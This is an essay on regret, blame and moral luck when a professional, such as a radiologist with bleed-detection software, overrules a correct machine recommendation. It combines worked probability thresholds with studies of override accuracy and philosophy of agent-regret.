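# Regret and responsibility when a professional overrules a machine that was right

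## What kind of error is this, and what is regret?

Professionals in several fields now receive a machine's recommendation but still make the final decision. They can follow it or overrule it, and either choice can turn out wrong. Regret over such an error is the painful thought that one would have brought about a better outcome by choosing differently. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have studied regret for decades, mostly through gambles, purchases, accidents and moral dilemmas. Very little of that work looks at professionals using machine recommendations, so applying it here takes some inference.

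In an invented case, a man comes to an emergency department at night with a headache after a fall. Software that screens head scans for bleeding flags a thin bright line under the skull. The radiologist on duty looks at the line, takes it for a scanner artefact and reports no bleed. The man goes home. The next afternoon he comes back drowsy, and a second scan shows a large bleed. A colleague reviews the first scan and finds that the line the software flagged was blood.

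### Four combinations

An override is a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Deference is a decision that follows the recommendation because the machine gave it, so a radiologist who spots the bleed unaided and agrees with the software is not deferring. A wrong override is overruling the machine when it is right, as the radiologist in the invented case did. Wrong deference is the opposite error, following the machine when it is wrong. Radiologists call the habit behind wrong deference automation bias. *Let us talk about mistakes* lists it among the field's common cognitive biases and recommends forming one's own impression before looking at the computer's findings.

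| | The bleed is there (machine right) | There is no bleed (machine wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **She dismisses the flag** | Wrong override. She finds out if the man gets worse and someone scans him again. | Right override. She usually hears nothing. |
| **She acts on the flag because the machine raised it** | Right deference. Further scans or surgery confirm the bleed, but she does not learn whether she would have caught it alone. | Wrong deference. A repeat scan or a senior colleague clears the man, at the cost of a night on the ward. |

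The doctor is more likely to hear about her wrong overrides than her right ones. After a wrong override the patient tends to come back, but after a right one she usually hears nothing, because the patient stays well and nobody has a reason to scan him again. Some wrong overrides stay hidden too, because a small bleed can clear up by itself, and then she never finds out that the software was right. Over a year of night shifts, the overrides she remembers will probably skew towards the ones that went badly.

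Whether a professional learns of an error depends largely on which way the recommendation points. If the software passes a scan as clean and the radiologist agrees, a missed bleed is a wrong deference, and it comes to light in the same way as the wrong override. The direction matters even more in bail decisions. A judge who releases a defendant against a risk tool's advice may hear about it if the defendant commits a crime, but a judge who detains one against the tool's advice never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Child-protection screeners see a risk score when they decide which reports of neglect to investigate, and they may never hear of a family they pass over again. In tennis, by contrast, when ball-tracking cameras review a line judge's call, the official learns the answer within seconds and in front of a crowd, though there the human calls first and the machine's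 call is final.

Feedback matters because regret involves a comparison. In *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007) give regret two preconditions: the person contributed to the outcome, and another decision would have turned out better. The second scan shows the radiologist that the flag was correct, but not that the man would have done better had she acted on it, since some bleeds end badly under any treatment. Her regret depends on whether treatment would have helped him, which she can usually only estimate.

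### Regret and its neighbours

Disappointment is the painful thought that things outside one's control could have turned out better. The radiologist may be disappointed that the hospital's scanner produces so many artefacts, or that the man waited until the afternoon to come back. She regrets dismissing the flag. Zeelenberg and Pieters borrow an example from the psychologist Janet Landman, in which a child is disappointed that the Tooth Fairy forgot a lost tooth and the parents regret the lapse.

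Regret and disappointment also feel different, though less sharply than their definitions suggest. In *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000), people recalled an intense episode of one emotion or the other and rated it on nine-point scales. Those recalling regret scored higher on feeling that they should have known better (7.32 against 5.75) and on wanting to kick themselves (7.11 against 5.16). Those recalling disappointment scored higher on feeling powerless (7.08 against 5.84). The paper concludes that these are different emotions. But the gaps are only a point or two, and both groups reported a fair amount of everything, so a radiologist who reports "regret" on a questionnaire may well also feel some disappointment. *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) uses the same distinction in one of the few experiments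 on machine advice, in which online participants imagined buying the wrong phone on an algorithm's suggestion.

Guilt is harder to distinguish from regret. Guilt is the painful thought of being at fault for a wrong or a harm, but people can also regret choices that wronged nobody, such as never having learned the saxophone. The psychologist Berndsen and colleagues proposed in 2004 that regret follows harm to oneself and guilt follows harm to others. In *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008) agreed about guilt but not about regret. They asked 50 people on a university campus to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor at night. In one version the participant trips over them and breaks a foot, and in the other the participant's mother does. Guilt was higher when the mother was hurt, at 7.76 out of 10 compared with 5.32.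 Regret was 7.16 compared with 6.28, a difference too small to rule out chance.

The correlations in that study matter more for the radiologist than the averages do. Ratings of regret and guilt correlated at 0.73 when the mother broke her foot and at 0.33 when the participant did. The radiologist's error harms someone else, so these results suggest that she will mostly feel regret and guilt together, and that a survey asking her only about regret will pick up some guilt. But an imagined accident is very different from harm to a real patient, so the exact figures are not a reliable guide to her case.

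Remorse is the painful thought of having wronged someone, and shame is the painful thought of having shown oneself to be a lesser person than one should be. Miceli and Castelfranchi, in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, distinguish shame, in which people judge themselves inadequate, from guilt, in which they judge themselves harmful. Morton, in *Cousins of Regret*, distinguishes regret, remorse, shame and guilt by whose point of view the person imagines. In remorse, the radiologist imagines how the dismissal looks to the patient. In shame, she imagines onlookers, perhaps her colleagues at the next case review, who find her less than admirable, and in guilt, she imagines an authority who condemns her. In regret, she need only imagine someone well informed who would have preferred the other action.

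Morton does not think these distinctions are very deep. He adds that a person can go on regretting a decision she accepts, on reflection, was right, much as she can fear a spider she knows is harmless. She need not believe the thought that gives the emotion its name. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* defends a compatible view, that a typical thought is part of what makes a feeling regret, but the thought without any painful feeling is not regret. Bernard Williams uses the related term "agent-regret" for the distinctive regret of a person who caused a harm, even without fault.

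### Regret as a quantity

Decision theorists define regret as the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made. This quantity can be large even if nobody feels anything.

We can illustrate regret with made-up scores for the man's outcome, out of 100. If there is a bleed, acting on the flag scores 90 and dismissing it scores 40. If there is no bleed, dismissing the flag scores 100 and acting on it scores 97, because he spends a night on the ward unnecessarily. Dismissing a correct flag therefore has a regret of 90 − 40 = 50, and acting on a false one has a regret of 100 − 97 = 3. The other two combinations have zero regret.

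One old rule, which Zeelenberg and Pieters trace to Leonard Savage among others, is to choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Here that means acting on every flag, since the worst regret is 3 for acting and 50 for dismissing. Critics object that the rule ignores probabilities, which can change which option is better. Suppose the radiologist has looked hard at the bright line and has good grounds for putting the chance of a bleed at 2 in 100. The expected regret of dismissing the flag is 0.02 × 50 = 1, and the expected regret of acting on it is 0.98 × 3 = 2.94. Dismissing was therefore the better bet, even though the man came back with a bleed and the regret in his case is 50.

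People can also feel regret when the number is zero. Zeelenberg and Pieters use the economist Robert Sugden's example of someone who drives home from a party slightly drunk, arrives safely, and the next morning regrets having driven. Nothing went badly, so the driver regrets how the decision was made, which they call process regret, as opposed to outcome regret. A radiologist who dismissed a flag without opening the image, and was lucky, could feel the same.

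### A bad outcome, a false belief and a bad decision

"She got it wrong" can therefore mean that the outcome was bad, because the man was harmed, or that the radiologist's belief that there was no bleed was false. It can also mean that she made a bad decision, but that depends on what she knew at the time and what was at stake. Given the numbers above, she decided well. If she had dismissed the flag without looking, she would have decided badly even if the scan had been clean.

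People often judge a decision by its result instead of by what was known when it was made, an error called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of the people who have it. The students rated that decision at 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although every other fact was the same. In 46% of the matched pairs, the student gave both versions the same rating, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the experiment with 692 online participants under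 a preregistered plan and also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Outcomes should sometimes count in judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge knows less than the decision-maker did, a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision, which is why they told their students everything relevant. Someone reviewing the radiologist's case knows only part of what she knew, because the log shows the flag, the time and the dismissal but not what she saw in the bright line. So the reviewer can reasonably give the outcome some weight, but it's hard to say how much.

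Hindsight bias is a different mistake, in which someone who knows the result overestimates how foreseeable it was. A reviewer who accepts that the chance of a bleed was 2 in 100 but still marks the decision down because the man was harmed shows outcome bias. It is hindsight bias if the reviewer looks at the first scan and feels that the chance must have been more like 1 in 2. The same person can make both errors.

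Roese and Vohs (2012) open their review, *Hindsight Bias*, with a case like the radiologist's, in which a patient sues a physician for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later X-ray showing an unmistakable growth, testifies that the first should have seen it. Roese and Vohs distinguish between misremembering one's earlier judgement, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. All three could affect the radiologist. By the following week, she may remember having a brief doubt about the bright line, though she had none, and regret ignoring it.

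Radiology is especially vulnerable to hindsight because the image is kept. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it too and are hard to persuade that a trained radiologist had any excuse for missing it. A software mark on the same spot presumably makes them even harder to persuade, though that is a guess. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* notes that reviewers decide in retrospect whether a diagnostic error occurred, when they already know more about the correct diagnosis.

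This leaves three questions about the radiologist's regret. The first is whether it is warranted, given that a sound 2-in-100 judgement will be wrong about twice in every hundred such scans. The second is what causes it. The harm might be enough, or she might also have to know that the choice was hers, or that a correct recommendation was on the screen when she made it. Zeelenberg and Pieters hold that people feel less regret the better they can justify a decision. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, conjectures from similar premises that relying on an opaque model leaves people more open to regret, because they cannot explain why they decided as they did. If so, wrongly deferring to a model could hurt more than one would expect. The third question is what a practitioner can learn from the regret about the next flag. The radiologist can probably learn very little if she looked carefully and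 the 2-in-100 chance came up, but she may learn a good deal if she glanced at the image for four seconds.

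## When was it a mistake to overrule the machine?

Whether the radiologist was wrong to dismiss the flag depends on how likely a bleed was on the evidence she had, and on how much worse it is to miss a bleed than to keep a healthy man in overnight. The harm to the man does not settle it, because the evidence she had was her own reading of the scan and the software's flag.

To answer the question with invented rates, suppose that 10% of the head scans the radiologist reads at night show a bleed. The software flags 90% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the clean scans (its specificity). The radiologist catches 80% of the bleeds and clears 95% of the clean scans. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth, so she is no more likely to miss a bleed when the software misses it, and no more likely to see a bleed in a clean scan when the software flags it.

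### The chance of a bleed

Of every 1,000 scans, 100 contain a bleed and 900 are clean. The software flags 90 of the 100 bleeds and 90 of the 900 clean scans, so a flag on its own means a 50% chance of a bleed. When the radiologist reads the 180 flagged scans, she misses 18 of the 90 bleeds (20%) and clears 85.5 of the 90 clean scans (95%). She therefore reads 103.5 flagged scans as clean, and 18 of those, or about 17%, contain a bleed.

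Working in odds gives the same answer faster. Before anyone looks, the odds of a bleed are 1 to 9. A flag is nine times as likely with a bleed as without one (0.90 ÷ 0.10), which brings the odds to 1 to 1. A negative reading is 0.21 times as likely with a bleed as without one (0.20 ÷ 0.95), which brings the odds to 0.21 to 1, or 17% again.

| Chance of a bleed | She sees a bleed | She sees no bleed |
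|---|---|---|
| **Software flags the scan** | 94% | 17% |
| **Software passes the scan** | 16% | 0.3% |

Without the software, her negative reading would have left a 2.3% chance of a bleed. The flag made a bleed more than seven times as likely, but there was still an 83% chance that there was none, so it was reasonable for her to believe the line was an artefact.

### The action threshold

A 17% chance of a bleed could still be too high to justify sending him home. Suppose that missing a bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance of a bleed is p, dismissing the flag has an expected harm of 10 × p and acting on it has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%. This is the action threshold, the probability of disease above which acting is better than not acting, and the man's 17% chance was well above it.

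Among 100 men with a flagged scan that she reads as clean, about 17 have a bleed and 83 don't. If missing a bleed is ten times as bad as keeping a man on the ward overnight unnecessarily, sending them all home does about 170 units of harm, and keeping them all in does about 83. It was therefore unreasonable to dismiss the flag, even though it was reasonable to believe there was no bleed. The same would be true if the line had turned out to be an artefact, as it does for about 83 of the 100. Whether a doctor whose patient turned out to have no bleed has as much to regret is a question about moral luck.

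The verdict flips if a miss is less than 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm, or if fewer than about 5% of the scans show a bleed, as might happen in a department that scans nearly everyone who bumps their head. The quality of her reading also matters. If she glanced at the image for a few seconds, and such glances catch only half the bleeds, the chance that the flag she dismissed marked a real bleed was about 34%.

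The ten-to-one ratio is a value judgement, and two careful doctors could disagree about it. If we score the man's outcome as before, a miss loses 50 points and a false alarm loses 3, so the ratio is nearly 17 to 1 and the threshold is about 6%. A doctor may also shift her threshold because she expects to regret one error more than the other.

A professional can therefore overrule the machine because she disagrees about the facts or about how bad each outcome would be. A radiologist who accepts that the chance of a bleed is 17%, but thinks a night on the ward is nearly as bad as a missed bleed, has not misread the scan. Most people would say her priorities are wrong, but more training in reading scans would not change them.

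The radiologist probably didn't know these rates, and she couldn't be expected to do this sum in her head at two in the morning. It still seems reasonable to expect her to know roughly how often a flag turns out to be real, if the hospital has told her. If it hasn't, some of the blame belongs to whoever installed the software. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) remark in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* that developers who want people to adopt a product are unlikely to advertise its weaknesses.

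### Shared errors and broken legs

The weakest assumption is that the radiologist and the software make errors independently. Both are more likely to miss a bleed when it is faint, and both can mistake a streak on the scan for blood.

Shared misses lower the 17%, while shared false alarms raise it. Suppose she misses all 10 of the bleeds the software misses. Only 10 of her 20 misses are then on flagged scans, and the chance that a flag she dismisses marks a real bleed falls to about 10%. Now suppose the misses are independent again, but the software also flags all 45 of the clean scans she mistakes for bleeds. She then clears only 45 of the 90 false flags, and the chance rises to 29%. With these error rates, the chance stays between 10% and 31% however the errors overlap.

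So shared errors cannot justify the dismissal here, though it's close at the low end. If a miss were only eight times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 11%, and the most favourable pattern of shared errors would excuse her. Shared misses are a bigger problem when she and the software agree. If both find nothing, the chance of a bleed is 0.3% when their errors are independent, but 1.3% if she misses everything the software misses.

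A professional can be right to overrule the machine because of private information, meaning something the professional knows and the machine has no access to. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick with the prediction, however good the formula's record, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

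The radiologist's equivalent might be a fault in the scanner. Suppose she has seen the same bright line in the same place on every scan since midnight, and the software has flagged all of them. The flag would then appear whether or not the man had a bleed, so it isn't evidence of one. The chance of a bleed goes back to 2.3%, the figure based on her own reading, assuming the artefact doesn't also make a real bleed harder to see. Because that is below the threshold, she is right to dismiss the flag, and if the man turns out to have a bleed, she was unlucky.

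A vague suspicion about the scanner would not be enough to justify dismissing the flag. If the fault may be real, the probability of a bleed is between 2.3% and 17%, and it drops below 9% only if she is at least 55% sure of the fault, given everything she has seen. Private information can also be a reason not to dismiss the flag. If the man takes blood thinners, and 20% of such patients have a bleed, the probability of a bleed after a flag and a negative reading is 32%.

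### How much weight should the machine's output get?

Clinicians disagree about when it is a mistake to overrule the machine. In the interviews reported in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some interviewees who used AI when unsure about a mole compared it to asking a more expert colleague, while others compared it to asking a peer or someone less expert.

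Philosophers have often started from peer disagreement. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes their definition of peer disagreement, in which two equally competent parties disagree about a proposition in their field. On the equal-weight view, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should become less confident and give both opinions the same weight.

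One way to do that, described in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, is to add the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescale them. For the flagged scan, this means averaging the 50% based on the flag and the 2.3% based on her reading, which gives 26%. That is too high but leads to the same decision. Averaging does worse when she and the algorithm agree. If she sees a bleed too, her reading alone supports 64%, so the average is 57%, when the true figure is 94%. Two independent findings of blood should make her more confident than either one alone, but an average can't be higher than the larger of the two probabilities.

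Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that the machine is a peer. Two doctors who disagree can give each other reasons, and one of them may change her mind. An opaque diagnostic system is accurate but cannot exchange reasons with the doctor, so she must either adopt a finding she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to say properly why. The argument is strong on responsibility and explanation but weaker on probability, because a flag from a system with a known error rate is evidence even without an explanation, and doctors already treat many blood tests this way.

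A stronger view treats the machine as an authority whose output replaces the doctor's own reasons. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) follow the philosopher Arnon Keren, who holds that an authority's word is a reason to disregard one's other evidence. They attribute the clearest version to Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner meets her epistemic obligations by aligning her verdict with that of a superior system, but who also worry about what this does to patient-centred medicine. They place Grote and Berens near this view because Grote and Berens suggest that deferring seems reasonable when an algorithm has probably learned from several experts.

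In the invented case, treating the software as an authority leads to the right decision for a poor reason. The radiologist would put the chance of a bleed at 50% and keep the man in, ignoring her own reading of the scan, which should have lowered the chance to 17%. The same mistake leads to the wrong decision when the software clears a scan and she sees blood. If she deferred to the software, she would put the chance of a bleed at 1.2% and send the patient home. Her reading raises it to 16%, so she should override the software and act.

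Pozzi and colleagues also think that claims about the accuracy of medical AI are often inflated. If the software's specificity on the ward is 80% rather than the 90% on the label, it raises twice as many false flags, and the chance that a dismissed flag marked a real bleed drops from 17% to 9.5%, barely above the threshold.

In their own view, a machine's output is usually one piece of evidence among several. In their example, a 75-year-old with a history of intestinal bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An imaginary program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to give no treatment and watch closely, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with these drugs. The program draws on the outcomes of many similar patients, while the doctor has the patient's own account. The doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the program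 had proposed. The example also shows why the phrase "the machine was right" can mislead. There is a fact about whether a scan contains blood, but guidelines leave the treatment of such small clots open, so there may be no fact that makes one recommendation correct.

The calculation above fits this view best, because it uses the flag and the reading together without letting either cancel the other. But weighing evidence takes judgement, and Pozzi and colleagues do not offer a rule for how much an output should count. They note that the EU's AI Act and the World Health Organization's guidance require that people be able to override a system, but don't say when they should. Their example of an override that ended badly comes from outside medicine. In 2015, the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers crashed after a human overruled a computerised safety system, seriously injuring five people. They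 add that researchers seem to have paid little attention to patients harmed because someone overruled a correct AI.

The remaining position is that a disagreement with the machine is a reason to ask someone else. Under Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement", a doctor may go ahead if the machine confirms her diagnosis, but a second doctor must look if it contradicts her. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they describe the second doctor as breaking the tie. They also foresee that the first doctor could defeat the rule by looking at the machine's answer first and fitting her own to it.

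The rule does well on the invented rates. If a second radiologist, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, also reads the flagged scan as clean, the chance of a bleed falls from 17% to 4%, so dismissing the flag is reasonable. The table compares four policies over 1,000 scans, scoring each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10.

| Policy | Missed bleeds | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
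| The radiologist's reading decides | 20 | 45 | 245 |
| The software decides | 10 | 90 | 190 |
| Act if either finds a bleed | 2 | 131 | 151 |
| Ask a second radiologist when they disagree, and go with the majority | 7 | 11 | 83 |

The last row makes the rule look better than it is, because it leaves out the delay and the work of 152 extra readings, and assumes that two radiologists looking at the same bright line make unrelated mistakes. If the second radiologist misses half of the bleeds that the first one missed, her agreement lowers the chance of a bleed only to 10%, and the man should still stay. Pozzi and colleagues object that some conditions cannot wait for another opinion and that the second doctor may propose a third course of action. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* observes that patients are rarely equipped to judge between a doctor and a machine, so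 asking the patient to choose doesn't easily solve the problem.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) challenge the assumption that doctors have more to justify only when they disagree with the machine. The figures for shared misses give them some support, because agreement is less reassuring when the doctor and the machine tend to miss the same things. But even with the worst pattern of shared misses, the chance of a bleed after two negative findings is only 1.3%, so it makes sense to use scarce second readings for cases where the doctor and the machine disagree.

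### How often are overrides right?

Real overrides have a poor record where researchers have measured them, though no study described here involved head scans. Lehner and colleagues show why one might expect this. They imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user accepts half of the advice but cannot tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user is right only 40% of the time, because considering it has used up time. Together they are right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of the time, worse than either alone. Even with no time lost, they would reach only 65%.

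Following an aid's advice selectively improves accuracy if the user can tell when the aid is wrong. In one model, a user who accepts 90% of the correct advice and only 10% of the incorrect advice is right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for the aid alone.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested how well 13 ear specialists and trainees judged when to overrule an AI. Each diagnosed 100 images of eardrums alone and then, three months later, with the AI's prediction on the screen. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379 (95.9%). They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (31.7%). The junior residents were right in 8 of their 48 rejections, and the professors in 11 of 26.

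Despite the gap between 95.9% and 31.7%, the clinicians showed some skill in choosing which advice to reject. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 100 images. The clinicians rejected between two-thirds and three-quarters of its wrong diagnoses but only 13–16% of its correct ones, as calculated from the published counts. But its correct diagnoses were so much more common that wrong overrides still outnumbered right ones. The clinicians ended up right in 83% of the disagreements, whereas accepting every AI diagnosis would have made them right in at least 87%.

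These conditions favoured the AI. Yi and colleagues included only images on which two experts had agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. The clinicians saw a single still image, could not examine the patient, and took a median of three seconds per reading. The three-month gap also makes it harder to tell what counts as an override. In 33 readings, clinicians who had originally agreed with a correct AI diagnosis went against it the second time. Yi and colleagues attributed this to ordinary inconsistency.

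The pattern was similar when 22 endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) report that the endoscopists reached a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI advice in 16% of all decisions. Based on their counts, 55 of the 220 final decisions that went against the AI were right (25%). The four experts did no better than the rest, with 14 right out of 60.

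Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" would have led to about 16% more correct assessments, but that overstates the gain. Always following the AI would have fixed 165 wrong overrides but undone the 55 right ones, for a net gain of 110 decisions out of 1,034, or about 11 percentage points. In interviews afterwards, the endoscopists often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". Experts can sometimes sense things they cannot put into words, but such a feeling is a much weaker reason to overrule a machine than a clear fact the machine lacks, such as a broken leg.

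The share of overrides that turn out right is a poor guide to whether they were mistakes. At the invented rates, the radiologist should not dismiss flags, even though she is right 83% of the time when she does. She is right only 16% of the time when she acts on suspected blood that the software did not flag, but she should keep doing so. The headline figures from the ear and oesophagus studies combine both kinds of override. A low success rate could reflect bad judgement or doctors' willingness to raise several false alarms rather than miss one cancer.

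Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem in a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they often override the recommendation. Some may do so only because they prefer to release more people or fewer. So the researchers compared misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, among the defendants each judge released and among those the algorithm would have released at the same overall release rate. In this comparison, a judge who differs from the algorithm only in how much risk she tolerates would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

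About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. These figures are estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. They use the near-random assignment of cases to judges to fill that gap. The results held up under several alternative methods and definitions of misconduct.

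The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues think the better judges did better because of how they used private information, but call the evidence for this suggestive. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which entered the risk score. The worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

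## Is there anything to regret if the decision was reasonable?

The radiologist should have kept the man in if the chance of a bleed was 17%. In the scanner-fault case, she had seen the same bright line on every scan since midnight, so the chance was 2.3% and she was right to dismiss the flag. Philosophers disagree about whether she has anything to regret if the man in that case had a bleed anyway. Their examples are mostly traffic accidents rather than professionals overruling machines.

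### The lorry driver

In 1976, Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. Williams expected the driver to feel something beyond a bystander's regret that the child died. The driver regrets that he killed the child, and he wants to make amends to the parents. Williams called this agent-regret. Sussman (2014) explains in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that a payment from a common insurance fund would not satisfy the driver, because he feels that he has to do something himself.

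Friends will tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, but they would think less of him if he said so himself and drove on. MacKenzie (2017), in *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, finds this puzzling, because they would be criticising him for the reaction they had recommended. Williams thought only "an insane concept of rationality" would rule out agent-regret.

The radiologist who knew about the scanner fault is in a similar position, but she did not start the harm she failed to prevent, which counts in her favour. The bleed was there before she looked at the scan, whereas the lorry killed the child. Sussman describes a closer case, in which a doctor refuses to treat someone he reasonably but wrongly believes is faking an illness. Sussman thinks agent-regret is appropriate if the patient dies, even though he considers the doctor neither morally nor causally responsible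 for the death.

### Same flag, different luck

Suppose a colleague at another hospital dismisses a flag on the same night. The scan shows a line that looks just like the first one, and she has the same evidence and reasons the same way, but her patient has no bleed. Is the unlucky radiologist more to blame than her lucky colleague?

It seems that she can't be, if people are to blame only for what they control. This principle implies, according to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, that we shouldn't judge two people differently if they differ only in things beyond their control. The radiologists' cases differ only in whether the bright line was blood, which neither of them could tell.

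In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (not Kempt's co-author) points out that people don't stick to this principle. He thinks a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible but has no need to reproach himself, so his case is not yet one of moral luck. Moral luck arises when the driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. He will blame himself for the death if a child runs out and is killed, but only slightly, for the brakes, if no child runs out, even though he was equally negligent either way. Hartman, in *Against the Character Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, describes the problem as a contradiction, because people tend to think both that two such drivers are equally blameworthy and that they are not.

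So Nagel's puzzle mainly concerns radiologists who dismiss a flag at 17%. He suggests that in cases of negligence, the blame people assign is roughly the degree of negligence multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. The radiologist who knew about the scanner fault gets no blame however badly the man does, because she wasn't negligent. Taken literally, the formula also gives no blame to a colleague who dismissed a flag at 17% if the patient came to no harm. That can't be quite what Nagel means, since his lucky negligent driver still blames himself a little.

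Nagel is less forgiving about decisions under uncertainty. He denies that people must always have a choice that, given what they knew, would put them beyond reproach. His examples are mostly large gambles, such as starting a revolution, where the leader knows in advance that failure will make him responsible for great and pointless suffering. The leader could choose not to start the revolution, but the radiologist had to give some answer about the scan, and any answer could have been wrong. It is therefore harder to say that she took a moral gamble when she gave the answer her evidence supported.

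Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, holds that equal fault deserves equal blame, and explains why people blame unlucky wrongdoers more anyway. We are more likely to hear about a careless act if it does damage. When we hear of damage, we suspect carelessness, often correctly. We are also more upset when an act does damage, and blaming someone gives us an outlet for our anger. These tendencies could affect how a hospital treats the unlucky radiologist, but they don't justify blaming her more than her colleague once we know that both had the same evidence and reasoned the same way.

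Someone might object that the unlucky radiologist did something worse, because she sent home a man with a bleed and her colleague didn't. Wolf considers the same objection about a driver who runs over a child and calls it a linguistic trick. The two drivers' acts differ only because of events outside their control, and the question is whether such events can affect blame.

### What good does the regret do?

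If the two radiologists deserve equal blame, we need some other reason for the unlucky one to feel worse, and there may not be one. The best-known sceptic about regret is Bittner (1992), in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*. As later philosophers summarise his argument, regret adds a second misery to the first and repairs nothing. If the radiologist loses sleep, for example, the man still has a brain injury. This argument applies to bad decisions as much as to good ones. McQueen (2017), in *When should we regret?*, argues more narrowly that people should not regret a decision that was justified by the reasons they had at the time.

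The obvious reply to Bittner, that people learn from regret, doesn't help much here, because a reasonable decision leaves little to correct and the radiologist could learn from the case file without suffering over it. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace offers a reply that doesn't depend on learning. On his view, as Holroyd (2017) describes it in *On Regretting Things I Didn't Do and Couldn't Have Done*, regret looks backwards but is closely connected with what a person goes on valuing. If the radiologist still cares about her patients, the thought of this one should hurt. A sceptic could answer that sadness would show the same care, so her care doesn't explain why she should dwell on her own part in what happened.

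Wolf imagines two truck drivers who have both put off a brake check, which makes an accident 10% more likely. One kills a child. He has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and wants to do something for the family. The other reads about the accident in the paper, books a brake check and drives to work. Neither reaction seems wrong, but we would be appalled if the driver who killed the child reacted like the other one.

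Wolf's explanation is that the driver who killed the child has an occasion to show a virtue that Wolf has no name for. It involves taking responsibility for the results of one's actions beyond what strict fault requires. Someone with this virtue who knocks over a vase offers to pay for it even if it isn't clear who was at fault. This is partly generosity and partly, Wolf thinks, a healthy acceptance that what we do, including by accident, is part of who we are. A radiologist with this virtue would want to see the man and tell him what had happened, without using the 2.3% as an excuse.

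This partly answers Bittner. Regret can't undo the injury, but an explanation and an apology may do the man some good. Bittner could reply that the radiologist can provide both without feeling pain. Perhaps she can, though many patients would think less of an apology from someone who felt nothing.

Sussman objects that Wolf doesn't explain why the virtue she describes should cover harms that people cause but not harms that they fail to prevent. This matters for a missed bleed, though finding the bleed was the radiologist's job, and most bystanders have no such duty to prevent most harms. He also objects that Wolf removes the self-reproach and the urge to make amends, leaving a kind of regret that the driver's family could share. This second objection seems unfair, since Wolf's driver wants to help the child's family and the virtue explicitly includes apology and compensation.

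MacKenzie compares agent-regret to embarrassment. Suppose an airline loses a guest's luggage, and he turns up to a black-tie wedding in a ripped T-shirt. He should be embarrassed and apologise, and the couple should tell him there is no need. Etiquette calls for these responses even if nobody thinks he was at fault. MacKenzie argues that a similar social practice helps people deal with bad moral luck. We can ask whether someone's agent-regret fits the rules of that practice, and whether the practice is worth having. But she thinks it makes no sense to ask, as philosophers have, whether the feeling, taken alone, matches our best theory of blame.

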